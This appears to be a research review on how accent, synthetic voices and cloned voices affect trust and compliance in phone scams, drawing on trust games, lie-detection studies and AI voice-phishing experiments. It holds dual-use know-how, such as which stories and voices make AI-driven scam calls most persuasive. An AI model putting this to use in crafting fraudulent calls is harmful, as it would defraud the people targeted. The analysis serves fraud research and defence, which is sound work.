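- A few participants noticed that the voice was synthetic and distrusted it for that reason. If the software did US English better than a Chinese accent, the comparison would partly measure the quality of the software.
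- First language is a poor guide to a person's own accent. Someone who grew up in Texas speaking Spanish at home may speak English with a General American accent, in which case the US voice is the one that sounds like them.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) cites the poster as showing that ethnicity and accent cues affect people's susceptibility to scam calls. The poster's study had 35 people per group, too few to support that claim. The paper's own experiment adds no evidence for it, because it used only American speakers to keep accent from confounding the results.

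The poster is still some evidence against the idea that people always respond best to their own accent. If that were true, all three groups should have leaned towards the accent of their first language, but two leaned the other way. One real exception is enough to disprove the rule, so weak evidence can count for more against it than it would in support of a new rule. But the last objection on the list applies here too. If most of the Spanish speakers in fact had American accents, they would have been favouring their own accent after all.

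### Trust when money changes hands

Economists measure trust with games in which one player sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to send back. The sender bets that a stranger is honest, much like someone who moves savings at a caller's request. The games differ from phone fraud in that the second player only has to seem fair and doesn't have to lie about who they are.

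In Torre and colleagues' version, a standard accent attracted larger investments, but the effect was modest. In each round, players had £8 of pretend money and heard a simulated partner say a sentence before choosing how much to invest. They invested £4.55 on average with partners who had a standard southern English accent, and between £4.14 and £4.26 with those who had Plymouth, London or Birmingham accents, a gap of 4% to 5% of the stake. The partner's behaviour mattered about ten times as much, since players invested £6.14 with partners who returned generous sums and £2.40 with those who didn't. Of the 84 players, 44 came from south-west England, where Plymouth is, yet the Plymouth accent did no better than the others. Some of those 44 may have spoken with a standard accent.

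A more prestigious accent also helped in South Africa. In Yagman and Keswell's *Accents, Race and Discrimination*, players saw a photograph of their partner and heard the partner read in English for ten seconds. When both players were Black men, offers were 19.5% higher if the partner had a mother-tongue English accent. Women responded less to these cues.

In *Accents, group identity, and trust behaviors* (Batsaikhan, He and Li, 2021), Singaporean Chinese players heard partners with either a local or a mainland Chinese accent, and favored those with the mainland accent. Batsaikhan and colleagues attribute this to the players' expectation that mainland speakers would return more money than fellow Singaporeans. A separate experiment ruled out the speed and pitch of the voices as the reason.

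The clearest evidence that people favour their own accent comes from Germany. In *The Effect of Perceived Regional Accents on Individual Economic Behavior* (Heblich, Lameli and Riener, 2015), people took a set of mental tests and chose whether to cooperate or compete with a randomly matched partner. They were more inclined to cooperate with someone who had the accent of their home region, according to the summary in *Familiarity Determines Whether Accent Affects Attitudes and Behaviors of the Listener*. In that paper's own investment game, Chinese students trusted strangers with a Henan accent less, but all 26 players spoke standard Mandarin, so the game can't separate a preference for their own accent from a preference for the prestigious one. The reported investments are also impossible, averaging 14 to 17 yuan when each player had only 10 yuan to invest.

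Beliefs about how fair each group is would explain the results in these four countries better than a general liking for one's own accent. People would favour the accent of whichever group they expect to be fairer, whether that is their own or another. Only the Singapore researchers asked players what they expected, so this explanation is a guess for the other three countries.

### Calls that ask for time or a donation

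Survey companies ring strangers and ask them for a favour, so their records are a good place to look for an effect of accent. The people who answer don't know anyone is studying the caller's voice. Jans, Dayton and McDonough review the few available studies in *You're Not From Around Here, Are You?* In an older American study, interviewers with "standard American" pronunciation got fewer refusals. Conrad, Broome and colleagues (2013) found in *Interviewer speech and the success of survey invitations* that neither the interviewer's accent nor a match with the listener's accent made a difference. However, accent was a side question in that research, and they reported only one measure of similarity.

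Jans and colleagues suggest that accent may have mattered more a generation ago, when people stayed on the line long enough for an interviewer's voice to influence them. Scammers face the same limit, since an accent can't influence someone who doesn't pick up. Jans and colleagues also warn that an average near zero can hide opposite effects in different groups. A Southern accent might make people more cooperative in Georgia and less cooperative in Boston, and a national study would show no overall effect.

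Their paper describes a planned study and has no results of its own, but part of the plan would suit research on scams. They would sort calls into seven outcomes, from hanging up at once to finishing the interview, instead of recording only whether someone took part. A study of scam calls could likewise count people who hang up, ask questions, promise to call back or give partial details. Each call would then yield more information, so the study would need fewer people to find an effect.

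Fundraising offers less evidence. In *The role of social connections in charitable fundraising*, List describes a door-to-door appeal to more than 2,000 households that found limited evidence that people give more to fundraisers of their own race or gender. The fundraisers asked in person, and the experiment didn't vary their accents. In sales, if Krisp's own figure for its accent conversion is right, some customers do respond to a more local-sounding voice, at least when the offer is genuine.

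### When the wrong accent gives a caller away

Two people in the Arizona experiment gave the caller's Indian accent as one reason they hadn't believed him. Arizona State University's *Study reveals how phone phishing catches its prey* mentions that a foreign accent added to some people's suspicions, but not that there were only two of them. Nobody gave an American accent as a reason for believing a call. The people who explained why the payroll scam had convinced them had all heard an American synthetic voice. They mentioned wanting their pay or bonus, the number on the screen, trusting their work phone, or being asked for only four digits. Two said the call sounded legitimate, which might refer partly to the voice.

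We would expect this asymmetry if listeners use accent as evidence about who is calling. Suppose someone gets 200 calls from people who say they are from the tax office, half of them scams, and believes that 95 of the 100 real callers and 70 of the 100 scammers have American accents. If a caller has an American accent, the chance of a scam is 70 in 165, or 42%, which is only a little below the 50% they started with. If the caller has any other accent, the chance is 30 in 35, or 86%. An expected accent changes the estimate little because most callers of both kinds have it, while an unexpected one raises it a lot because it is much rarer among real callers than among scammers.

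The listener will probably also hang up on the five real officials with other accents. The listener's beliefs about accents may be wrong too, and news reports about Indian call-centre scams could easily make people overestimate how strongly an Indian accent indicates a scam. When real callers are as likely as scammers to have a particular accent, as may be true of a bank with call centres abroad, that accent shouldn't raise suspicion.

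On this account, accent conversion helps a scammer mainly by removing one warning sign, and leaves the others in place. All four people in the Indian-accent group who recorded a reason for their doubts said that the IRS wouldn't make such a call, and two of them also mentioned the accent. With an American voice, the caller would still have told a story that none of the four believed. Tu and colleagues accordingly recommend countering impersonation through public education and authenticated caller ID, and propose nothing about accents.

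The preference for US English among Ray's Spanish and Chinese speakers would also fit if they expected a pharmacy or Medicare to sound American, but the survey didn't include that question. No one has published a field test of local against standard accents in scam calls, which is the choice a scammer would face in Dundee. If people there expect their bank's staff to have all sorts of British accents, a southern English voice won't arouse much suspicion, so a Dundee accent would do little to reduce it. Kirk said that a southern accent might make him suspect a scam, so for him a Dundee accent would help the caller. Asking a few hundred of the bank's customers which accents they expect from its staff would be a cheap way to find out how common his reaction is.

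## Whether an accent helps people notice a lie or a machine voice

Someone who doesn't hang up on an impostor at once may still hear that he is lying or that his voice is synthetic. These are separate skills. Research on detecting lies has mostly compared native speakers with foreign ones. For synthetic voices, Kirk has compared standard Scottish speech with the Dundee dialect.

### Lies in a second language

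Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of deception judgments*, combined the results of many experiments and found that people are only modestly good at spotting lies, and better with lies they can hear than with lies they can see. They also found that people tend to assume that whoever they are talking to is honest, a habit that an impostor on the phone depends on.

Listeners seem less inclined to believe non-native speakers than native ones. Da Silva and Leach (2013), in *Detecting Deception in Second-Language Speakers*, showed 51 students videos of 30 people who were lying or telling the truth about something they had done wrong. The students leaned towards "truth" for native English speakers and "lie" for second-language speakers. Evans and Michael (2013), in *Detecting Deception in Non-Native English Speakers*, also found a lean towards "lie" for Hispanic speakers with very limited English.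 According to FIU's *Non-native English speakers may be judged unfairly in interrogations* (2014), the people judging these speakers found them more nervous and their stories less sensible. Evans suggested that people struggling with a language pause more and give less detail, which listeners can take for signs of lying.

The most consistent result in this research is that people lean towards judging native speakers truthful and non-native speakers deceptive. Wylie, Pena, Miller and colleagues (2022) reviewed eleven studies in *Observers' accuracy in detecting deception in non-native speakers versus native speakers*, and most showed this lean. It is less clear whether non-native speakers' lies are harder to spot. In Leach, Snellings and Gazaille's *Observers' Language Proficiencies and the Detection of Non-native Speakers' Deception* (2017), 284 judges watched videos of people who had or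 hadn't cheated on a test, and were more accurate with native speakers. Solodukhin's thesis found that 132 judges did worst with beginners in English. But Castillo, Tyson and Mallard (2014), in *An Investigation of Accuracy and Bias in Cross-Cultural Lie Detection*, found Australian students poor judges in general, with no reliable difference between first- and second-language speakers. In an experiment summarised in Palo Alto University's *Lie Detection is More Effective When Speakers Provide Statements in their Non-native Language*, judges did best with the least fluent speakers.

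*Investigating deception in second language speakers* (Akehurst, Arnhold and colleagues, 2018) reports the experiment most relevant to phone fraud, because the speakers lied about who they were and some judges could only hear them. The researchers staged 52 interviews at an imaginary border. Half the interviewees spoke English as a second language, at a medium to high level. Some interviewees answered truthfully, while others spent up to five minutes memorising a false identity, much as a scammer learns a script. Then 128 native English-speaking students judged twelve interviews each, half of them honest. Each student judged either native or non-native speakers, in one of four formats: video with sound, silent video, sound alone or a typed transcript.

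When judges had only sound, their sensitivity (d′) was 0.21 for native speakers and −0.56 for non-native speakers. A judge with no bias towards either answer would be correct about 54% and 39% of the time at those levels. The negative figure means that judges tended to believe the non-native liars and doubt the honest non-native speakers. Video with sound gave much the same result. With silent video or a transcript, sensitivity did not differ reliably between native and non-native speakers, so something in how the non-native speakers sounded misled the judges.

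Akehurst and colleagues think the accent explains why judges failed to beat chance with non-native speakers. But the recordings also contained pauses and signs of nerves, and the non-native speakers reported having been more nervous than the native speakers (3.9 against 2.8 on a seven-point scale). The judges also can't simply have mistaken struggling for lying. The non-native speakers who lied reported more difficulty explaining their answers than those who told the truth, so judges who relied on that cue should have beaten chance.

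Part of the result may come from which people the researchers interviewed. The judges in each language group drew on the same 12 honest speakers and 12 liars, and only 16 judges heard each group with sound alone. If a few honest speakers happened to sound shifty, most judges who heard them would have taken them for liars. The −0.56 figure is therefore a poor guide to other foreign speakers, though it is no evidence that listeners can detect a foreign caller's lies.

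The lean towards "truth" was small in this experiment. The researchers measured it with β, where 1 means no lean and higher numbers mean a lean towards "truth". Native speakers averaged 1.24 and non-native speakers 1.06. Judges who had only the sound averaged 0.97 across both groups, so they had almost no tendency to believe speakers that a caller could exploit. However, they knew they were looking for liars, and people answering the phone usually aren't looking for them.

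### Whether knowing the accent helps

If listeners misjudge foreign speakers because the speech is unfamiliar, people who hear it often should do better. Evans and Michael tested this with 206 people in two groups, one mostly Hispanic and one not, who had very different experience of non-native speakers. Evans told FIU that she was surprised by how consistent the results were.

Leach and colleagues included judges who were themselves non-native speakers. *The effect of language proficiency on second-language lie detection*, a thesis on the same question with the same number of judges, reports that judges who were less proficient in English believed more speakers but were no better or worse at telling lies from truths. In signal detection terms, proficiency affected the judges' bias but not their sensitivity.

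Neither experiment involved regional accents, so they can't show whether a Dundonian would detect a Dundonian's lies better than a Londoner would. The safest forecast is that the Dundonian would do no better, since two kinds of experience with foreign speech made no difference to how well people detected lies in it.

Software could still help a liar who has a foreign accent. A fluent synthetic voice would remove both the accent and the hesitations, so listeners should trust the caller as much as they would a native speaker. An accent converter would probably remove less, because it works from the caller's own speech and may keep the pauses.

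### Human and AI voices in Scottish speech

*Eh? Aye!* (Kirk, 2025) tested whether listeners can tell human from AI voices in Scottish Standard English and Dundonian Scots. Its task, *MainTask_AI_vs_Human* (2024), used natural recordings of male speakers and versions of the same speakers with a new AI voice. Listeners heard six phrases in both varieties, such as "The dog had five puppies" and "The doag had fev puppies", and labelled each recording as human or AI.

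In the first experiment, 100 mostly Scottish listeners told the two kinds of voice apart better than chance. Dialect had no significant effect on their sensitivity, but it did affect their bias: they tended to answer "human", mainly for the Dundonian recordings. In the second experiment, 100 listeners from southern and eastern England were less sensitive overall. They also tended to answer "human", but more evenly across the two varieties.

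Abertay University reports scores of 57% for the Scottish listeners and 52% for the English listeners. Its wording suggests that these are the shares of human voices they recognised, but they could be the shares of all recordings they judged correctly. If the scores cover all recordings, d′ was roughly 0.35 for the Scottish listeners and 0.10 for the English ones. If the scores cover only human voices, d′ for the Scottish listeners was between 0 and about 0.35, because they beat chance while tending to answer "human". Either way, even listeners who knew the dialect were poor at picking out the synthetic voices.

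DIGIT reports that Kirk found people are far more likely to assume a voice is human when it sounds like them, which goes a little beyond the experiment. The listeners were mostly Scottish, but the dialect was Dundee's, which people from Glasgow or Inverness don't speak. The experiment shows a bias towards assuming a voice is human among people who probably know its dialect but don't necessarily speak it.

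The AI voices also had an advantage that a scammer's might lack. Kirk's software changed recordings of real speakers, so the dialect pronunciation and much of the rhythm probably came from a human. Text-to-speech software would have to produce both itself, and it still has trouble with uncommon accents. A scammer could avoid this problem by hiring someone from Dundee to speak through a voice changer, but that person could just as well make the call in their own voice.

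### Why a dialect might pass for human

Kirk attributes this tendency to what people expect of technology. He says Scottish people are used to devices that fail to understand them, let alone sound like them. He told DIGIT that "if technology has never spoken like you", you wouldn't expect it to now.

With these expectations, a listener could notice the same flaw in two voices and label them differently. Suppose the flaw is an odd pause that is twice as common in synthetic voices as in human ones. A listener who thinks half of the standard-accented voices in the test are synthetic will put the chance at two in three after hearing the pause, and answer "AI". If the same listener thinks only a fifth of the Dundonian voices are synthetic, the pause raises the chance to one in three, and the answer is "human". The listener heard the pause equally well both times, so the accent changes their bias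 without changing their sensitivity. Kirk found that pattern among his Scottish listeners.

The English results also fit the expectation account if people in southern England don't expect machines to speak either Scottish variety. But Kirk's experiments don't rule out other explanations. Listeners may hear "doag" and "fev" as everyday talk and the standard version as someone reading aloud, which sounds more like a machine. They may also give a warm local voice the benefit of the doubt. Kirk still qualifies the expectation account with "presumably" in *Vigilance towards AI voices can be nudged through a change in 'MINDSET'* (2026), a later study of warnings.

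Asking listeners how often they have heard a device speak each variety would test Kirk's explanation. If it is right, those who have heard a Dundonian device most often should be least inclined to answer "human". This bias should also fade as regional synthetic voices become common. In several years, a dialect should therefore disguise software less well than it did in Kirk's experiments, even if the software gets better at the dialect.

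### People who put on an accent

A scammer without software can try to imitate a local accent. Goodman and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence that cultural groups differ in their abilities to detect fake accents*, tested how well people in the UK and Ireland notice such imitations. About 50 speakers read sentences in their own accents and then imitated others. The seven accents were north-east England, Belfast, Dublin, Bristol, Glasgow, Essex and Received Pronunciation, the standard British accent. The researchers wrote sentences with sounds that differ between these accents, and kept the closest imitations. They then asked those speakers, and later more than 900 other people, whether the accents in recordings two to three seconds long were genuine.

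People judged accents correctly just over 60% of the time across about 12,000 responses, according to the University of Cambridge. They usually did better on their own accent. Listeners from Scotland, north-east England, Ireland and Northern Ireland judged their own accents correctly between about 65% and 85% of the time. Listeners from London, Essex and Bristol were less accurate on their own accents, ranging from just over 50% to between 65% and 75%. Some groups did worse than chance on other accents.

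Goodman and colleagues suggest that long conflict with outsiders, especially from south-east England, made people in places such as Belfast and Glasgow rely on accent to recognise their own group. Londoners hear a greater mix of accents and may be less alert to fakes. This explanation is plausible, but it was fitted to a regional pattern, and the study didn't measure conflict or how close-knit each place was. For predicting scams, the pattern matters more than its cause. It suggests that faking a Glasgow accent to people in Glasgow is riskier for a scammer than faking an Essex accent to people in Essex. The study didn't include Dundee.

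The ability to spot a faked accent should help people detect synthetic voices only when the software gets the accent wrong. People who spot an imitator are probably noticing a vowel that no local would use. A synthetic voice can contain similar mistakes if a clone drifts towards the accents most common in its training data, or if an accent converter only approximates the requested accent. If the software starts from a real local speaker, as Kirk's did, the vowels are right and the flaws are in breathing or pace, which a good ear for accents doesn't help people notice. Kirk's Scottish listeners were no better at telling real from synthetic voices in Dundonian than in standard speech, as we would expect if the software left the accent intact.

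A listener who notices a false accent might conclude that the caller is an outsider rather than a machine. On a fraudulent call, that conclusion would protect the listener just as well. Nobody seems to have tested this by playing local listeners genuine speakers, human imitators and text-to-speech voices with the same accent, and asking only whether each speaker is really from the area.

### Scam scripts read by software

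Bhatti and colleagues tested whether 22 Americans could tell AI voices from human ones in the openings of scam calls. The listeners heard 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds, about a compromised bank account, a tax problem, a lottery win or a game-show prize. Two men recorded the scripts, and two stock voices from the commercial service Play.ht read the same words, including "uh" and "um" at set points. The listeners could replay each clip once, and answered "AI", "human" or "uncertain". They were right 37.5% of the time.

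Bhatti and colleagues describe this as below chance, taking chance to be 50%. But they counted every "uncertain" as wrong, and random guessing among three answers would be right only 33% of the time. The paper gives the most common answer to each clip and the share of listeners who chose it. Together with the overall score, those shares imply that between 38 and about 70 of the 352 answers were "uncertain". Excluding those answers, the listeners were right between 42% and 47% of the time. The researchers' estimate of d′ is the better summary. It was close to zero, which means these listeners could not tell the two kinds of voice apart.

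The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight AI clips and "AI" for five of the eight human clips. Listeners treated hesitations, breathing and emotion as signs of a human, although the scripts put the same hesitations in both versions. Some attributed a human reader's flat delivery to software. The nine of the 22 listeners who had taken security awareness training got 6.4 clips right on average, compared with 6.0 for the whole group.

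The study had 22 listeners and two speakers of each kind, which is too few to estimate how often AI voices pass for human in general. Livelier human readers might have changed the result. But it does show that a stock voice that doesn't imitate a particular person can be good enough for the opening of a scam call.

In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026), 47 Americans listened to 20 clips and marked the stretches that sounded artificial. Five clips were human, five were fully synthetic and ten mixed human and synthetic speech. The listeners marked 8.3% of the fully synthetic speech and 3.6% of the human speech.

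The listeners did better than the 8.3% suggests. A single flag counted for about 0.4 seconds of speech, so someone who correctly flagged a ten-second synthetic clip once would score only around 5% on it. When the researchers combined everyone's marks, all five fully synthetic clips came out as partly synthetic, so the group had noticed something wrong but underestimated how much was fake. The combined d′ was still low, at 0.43. The listeners reported an average confidence of about 72%, but their combined verdicts were right on 60% of the clips.

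The scores in these four studies aren't comparable, because a listener with no ability at all would score differently in each.

| Study | Listeners | Reported score | Score with no ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk | 100 mostly Scottish, 100 English | 57% and 52% | 50% |
| Goodman and colleagues | More than 900 | Just over 60% | 50% |
| Bhatti and colleagues | 22 | 37.5% | 33% for random choice among three answers |
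| Erscoi and Kinnunen | 47 | 8.3% of fully synthetic speech marked | 0% for someone who never marks anything |

All four groups knew that some of the recordings were fake, but people answering the phone don't know this about a call. Erscoi and Kinnunen's listeners were also unusually careful, since only 50 of the 152 people who attempted the task passed the researchers' checks. But a call lasts longer than ten seconds, and the person answering can ask questions. A scripted voice may fail when interrupted, though software that can hold a conversation handles interruptions better.

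People may also sense a difference without acting on it. Erscoi and Kinnunen's listeners rated the fully synthetic clips lowest for quality, even though they left most of that speech unmarked. In *Does Speech Prosody Shape Social Perception Equally for AI and Human Voices?* (2025), 40 Chinese listeners rated clones made with Huawei's voice assistant as less humanlike and less trustworthy than the voices of the eight people who were cloned. The study in Queen Mary's summary found some AI voices more trustworthy than human ones, so the result probably depends on the software. Erscoi and Kinnunen warn that a scammer could still persuade a listener who feels that something is off, because the listener may not hang up.

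### From "human" to paying

None of these experiments measured whether people who believe a voice is human then pay. Kirk's phrases were about puppies. Bhatti and colleagues' scripts did ask for card numbers and account details, but the listeners only had to label the voice.

Recognising a machine voice doesn't always make people suspicious. The Arizona payroll scam may have tricked some staff with synthetic speech from 2017, which many of them could presumably recognise as synthetic. One of Bhatti and colleagues' listeners labelled a clip as AI because they assumed that the bank used an automated voice for customer service, so they didn't find the call itself suspicious.

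A forecaster therefore shouldn't treat the share of AI voices that pass for human as the share of calls that succeed, or assume that halving the first would halve the second. The two are probably more closely linked when the caller claims to be a person, such as an employee at the local branch, than when the caller claims to be an automated fraud alert.

An experiment like Harris and colleagues', with volunteers who have agreed to receive a fake scam call, could measure the link. The researchers would randomly assign each volunteer a human or synthetic caller with a local or standard accent, all reading the same script. They would record what each person gave away, then ask whether the caller had sounded human and where the caller had seemed to come from. Comparing the groups would show how much the voice and accent changed compliance. The answers about the voice would be weaker evidence,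 because people who had just given away their details might well say that the caller had sounded real.

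## When the voice resembles the listener or someone the listener knows

In nearly all the experiments so far, the voice belonged to a stranger, and listeners could learn from its accent only what group the speaker came from. With cloning software, a caller can use a voice with a timbre like the listener's, a copy of the listener's own voice, or a copy of a sister's. There is less evidence about voices with a closer personal connection to the listener. Hyun's team analysed thousands of sales pitches to study similar timbre, while a study of phone calls in the cloned voices of people's relatives and friends had only seven pairs of participants.

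### Voices with a similar timbre

Hyun scored timbre with mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, which describe how a sound's energy is spread across low and high frequencies. Comparing two people's coefficients measures how alike they sound without asking listeners to judge.

Her team first scored voices from *Shark Tank*, an American television series in which entrepreneurs ask a panel of investors for money. Similar voices were more persuasive across more than 7,000 pitches in 14 seasons, according to the University of Cincinnati's *AI can clone your voice. Why that's powerful — and dangerous*. That would be more than 500 pitches a season, so the figure probably counts each pitch once for every investor who heard it.

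Hyun's doctoral dissertation, *A Threat or a Promise?* (2023), compared the voices of spokespeople for 2,791 campaigns on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter with an average voice computed from a large sample of speakers. She used an average because Kickstarter has recordings of the people who ask for money but not of those who give it. Campaigns whose spokespeople had voices closer to the average raised more money and succeeded more often. The size of the effect is unclear because the university's account describes it as a rise in the success rate of hundreds of dollars per contributor, which mixes up two measures.

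Both analyses involve real money, which few studies of voices do. But nobody assigned the voices at random, so the results could have other explanations. An investor may prefer founders of the same age, region or social background, and those founders will tend to sound like the investor. Hyun told Nautilus that she controlled for gender and pitch, but those controls don't rule this out. Cepstral coefficients also change with how a person pronounces vowels, so some of what she scored as timbre may be accent.

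Another problem with the Kickstarter result is that an average voice may appeal to people for reasons other than resembling them. In *Social voice judgement is dyadic*, 110 listeners rated words spoken by women for attractiveness, likability, trustworthiness and dominance. The best predictor of all four ratings was how close the voice was to the average, ahead of how similar the listener's and speaker's personalities were. Hyun also found that the voice mattered less when Kickstarter's staff had endorsed a campaign. This suggests that people rely on a voice when they have little other information, but it doesn't show what makes the voice appealing.

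Hyun's laboratory studies are better suited to separating these explanations. In the five studies in her dissertation, people trusted a recommender with a similar voice more and were more likely to accept the recommendation, whether the recommender was a person or an AI imitation of one. An experiment like this rules out shared background only if the researchers randomly assign how similar a voice each person hears. If everyone hears the same few speakers, the listeners who sound most like them may also resemble them in other ways.

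People don't always trust the speakers who are most like them. In *Evaluating trustworthiness across ethnically diverse human and commercial synthesised voices*, Maltezou-Papastylianou, Scherer and Paulmann asked 60 White, 60 Black and 60 south Asian people in the UK to rate 12 voices. All three groups rated the White speakers as the most trustworthy. Accent may explain part of this, because the synthetic White voices had British accents, while the Black and south Asian ones had Nigerian and Indian accents. Most of the listeners were probably used to British accents, and many would have had one. The ratings may also reflect the individual speakers, since the study had only one man and one woman for each combination of ethnicity and voice type.

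In the same study, synthetic voices scored higher than people speaking neutrally but lower than people trying to sound trustworthy. Human scammers presumably try to sound trustworthy too, so the second comparison is the relevant one for fraud.

### The listener's own voice

The AI voices in Hyun's experiments resembled the participants' voices without matching them. She told Nautilus that an exact match might start to feel creepy. *VoiceMorph* (2025) estimated how much a voice has to change before its owner stops recognising it. The researchers gradually altered participants' own voices, and participants stopped recognising themselves at about 35% alteration (95% confidence interval 31% to 38%). Older participants still recognised themselves after heavier changes, although that result only just reached statistical significance. The experiment measured only recognition, so we can only guess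 whether a voice just past that point is especially persuasive.

In *Digital Lyrebirds*, Scott Schanke, Gordon Burtch and Gautam Ray tested copies of people's own voices in an investment game. Participants rang a freephone number and read out a consent statement, and software cloned their voices from the recording. Each participant then heard a message, in either their own cloned voice or another voice, from a partner who wanted them to hand over some money.

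Eyal Zamir explains the stakes in a review for the law journal Jotwell. The participant had $1.25 and could keep it or send it to the partner. A partner who received the money could keep $3.50 and leave the participant with nothing, or could roll a die. Rolling gave the partner $2.50 and gave the participant a five-in-six chance of getting $3.50 and otherwise nothing. A roll was worth about $2.92 to the participant on average, so sending the $1.25 made sense for anyone who thought the partner was at least 43% likely to roll.

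Participants were significantly more willing to send the money when they heard a clone of their own voice. The researchers told half of them that their partner was an AI agent, and found no evidence that this reduced the effect. The effect was larger when the audio was clearer, so it might be stronger with today's software.

*Dynamic Voice Clones Elicit Consumer Trust*, an earlier version of the work that Schanke, Burtch and Ray presented in 2022, reports an experiment with 1,118 players from the United States and Canada. The published statistics imply that about 86% of players who heard a clone of their own voice trusted the partner, compared with 83% of those who read a typed message, 79% of those who heard a standard male computer voice and 68% of those who got no message. The highest rate, 89.5%, was among players who heard a clone and knew that the partner was an AI agent.

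The clone reliably beat the standard voice but not the typed message. Gender could explain part of its seven-point lead over the standard voice, since that voice was always male and the clone was not. The 666 players in a follow-up trusted a voice more when it was closer to their own in pitch and three measures of voice quality. Pitch differs a lot between men and women, so gender could explain part of that result as well.

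Accent probably contributed little. The cloning model was trained on North American speech, and the researchers recruited only North Americans, partly to keep accents from influencing the results. The game therefore suggests that a voice can gain trust by resembling the listener's in ways other than accent.

The result on disclosure is easy to overstate. Schanke and colleagues cloned the voices from phone recordings and acknowledge that the clones were rough, so many players may have known they were hearing a machine before being told. People may also react differently to a sales call. Schanke and colleagues cite an experiment by a Chinese finance company in which customers renewed 79.7% fewer loans when the software announced that it was a machine. Zamir adds that the players learned only that their partner was a bot, and that telling them it was imitating their own voice might have made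 a difference.

Copying a target's own voice doesn't seem worth a scammer's effort. The scammer needs a recording of each target, which can come from a short spam call, according to Nautilus. The expected gain is a few percentage points in a game for $1.25, and the target might recognise the voice. Cloning someone the target knows also requires a recording, but it lets the scammer pretend to be that person.

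### A friend's or relative's voice

People who know a speaker tend to judge a clone of that person's voice less favourably than strangers do. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, researchers recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. Forty-seven of these participants rated recordings and clones of their own voice and their friend's, and 47 strangers rated the same voices. Those who knew the speaker found the clones about as trustworthy as the recordings or less so, while strangers tended to rate the clones higher. The researchers suggest that cloning software shifts a speaker's accent and style towards a norm that people prefer.

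The smoothing would help a scammer impersonating a bank, but it's a disadvantage when impersonating a daughter because it removes some of what makes the voice hers. Familiar listeners rated clones higher when they thought the clones were closer to the original, so better software should narrow the gap. Trustworthiness ratings also don't show whether listeners knew who was speaking, since a mother might think her daughter sounds a little flat and still be sure it is her.

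*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) describes a test closer to an actual scam. The researchers recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends, cloned one person's voice in each pair, and called the other in that voice from what appeared to be a trusted number. From the participants' accounts, they concluded that a familiar voice from a trusted number is highly persuasive, particularly in a family emergency. The participants saw no immediate defence other than agreeing on a code word in advance.

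Seven pairs are enough to show how such a call unfolds, but too few to estimate how often one succeeds. Even if all seven people had complied, a true success rate as low as 59% would be consistent with the result. The researchers also used the cloned voice and the trusted number together, so the number may account for much of the calls' success. Someone whose phone displays "Mum" expects to hear their mother and may not listen critically to the voice.

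### A survey of 4,100 Americans

*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on AI scam calls. The researchers recruited 4,100 people to represent American adults who use the internet, and randomly assigned each to one of 37 conditions. Each person heard one recording or read one transcript, then rated the caller on five-point scales and said whether they would comply. The researchers also interviewed 12 people at length.

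The experiment combined scam stories with voices from six AI systems: Llama Full Duplex, Sesame, Gemini, OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode, Play.AI and ElevenLabs. For comparison, some people heard human callers or an ordinary message with no scam. In the ordinary messages, listeners rated Sesame's voice and a cloned voice from ElevenLabs about as humanlike as a real person's. Every rating fell when the message was a scam. This also happened with transcripts, so the story itself must have made people suspicious.

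Overall, 16.5% of the people who got an AI scam message said they would comply or were unsure, but the rate depended heavily on the story. The table compares each story with a fake Mastercard call. Odds are the number of people who would or might comply divided by the number who wouldn't. The last column converts the odds ratios into approximate rates, starting from the reported 36.1% for the sister story.

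| Scam story | Odds of complying, compared with Mastercard | Would or might comply |
|---|---|---|
| Mastercard | 1 | About 10% |
| Gmail account support | No reliable difference | Not calculated |
| Request for a donation | About 3 | About 24% |
| Police and grandmother | 3.1 | About 25% |
| Sister in distress, in a cloned voice | 5.33 | 36.1% |

These are answers to a survey question, and the people who were unsure might have refused once someone asked for their card number. In Tu and colleagues' field test, where the calls seemed real, the scam possibly tricked 3.7% of the people on the list. That figure isn't directly comparable with the survey rates, since many people in the field test never picked up the phone, but the survey rates are probably too high to use as success rates for real calls.

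Listeners identified AI voices as AI 70.3% of the time, but they recognised human callers as human only 24.3% to 45.8% of the time, depending on the recording. Treating "human" as the target response gives a sensitivity (d′) between about −0.16 and 0.43 and a response bias (c) between 0.32 and 0.61, so the listeners were poor at telling the two apart and leaned towards answering "AI". Kirk's listeners leaned towards "human", but nobody asked them for money or account details.

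Experience with AI didn't help. People who never used AI detected AI callers 54.4% of the time, compared with 51.2% for frequent users. For voice assistants, the figures were 53.9% for people who never used them and 46.1% for frequent users. These averages are lower than 70.3%, perhaps because they include the transcripts, where people were right 53% of the time.

The strongest predictor of compliance was how persuasive listeners found the caller, whether they thought the caller was human or AI. But people inclined to comply will naturally rate the caller as persuasive, so the rating may measure little more than their willingness to comply. It also can't show what made the caller persuasive, since a good voice could raise it as easily as a good script could.

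### Whose sister?

The experiment's 36.1% figure doesn't show that a cloned voice more than triples a scam's success rate from about 10%.

First, the voice almost certainly didn't belong to anyone the listener knew. Each of the 37 conditions had about 110 people on average, and the researchers played them recordings instead of phoning them and posing as their relatives. The cloned "sister" was therefore a stranger with a natural-sounding voice. Listeners had to imagine that they recognised her, so their answers show how they think they would respond to a sister in trouble.

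Second, the story and the voice changed together. The Mastercard, Gmail and donation scams all used the same five AI systems, while the sister scam used a clone made with ElevenLabs. The Mastercard and sister scams therefore differ in the caller's identity, the request, the emotion and the software, any of which could account for the gap.

The donation scam better shows how much the story matters. It used the same five AI systems as the Mastercard scam, so the threefold difference in odds between the two must come mostly from the message. When a human read the donation script, 32.6% of listeners would or might have complied, close to the 36.1% for the cloned sister. If both groups had about 110 people, the margin of error on the difference would be about 12 percentage points either way, so the cloned sister may have had no advantage over a human stranger asking for a donation.

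The main findings also don't compare accents. A survey of this size could have done so cheaply by having the same AI system read the Mastercard script in several accents. The 16.5% and 36.1% figures therefore can't help predict whether a Dundee accent would do better than a southern English one.

### The script or the voice

Heiding and colleagues conclude that the content and delivery of a message matter more than a perfect voice. The evidence supports this for callers who claim to be from a bank or a charity. The same voices got very different results with different stories. In the Arizona calls, the story also had a large effect, while the accent had no detectable effect.

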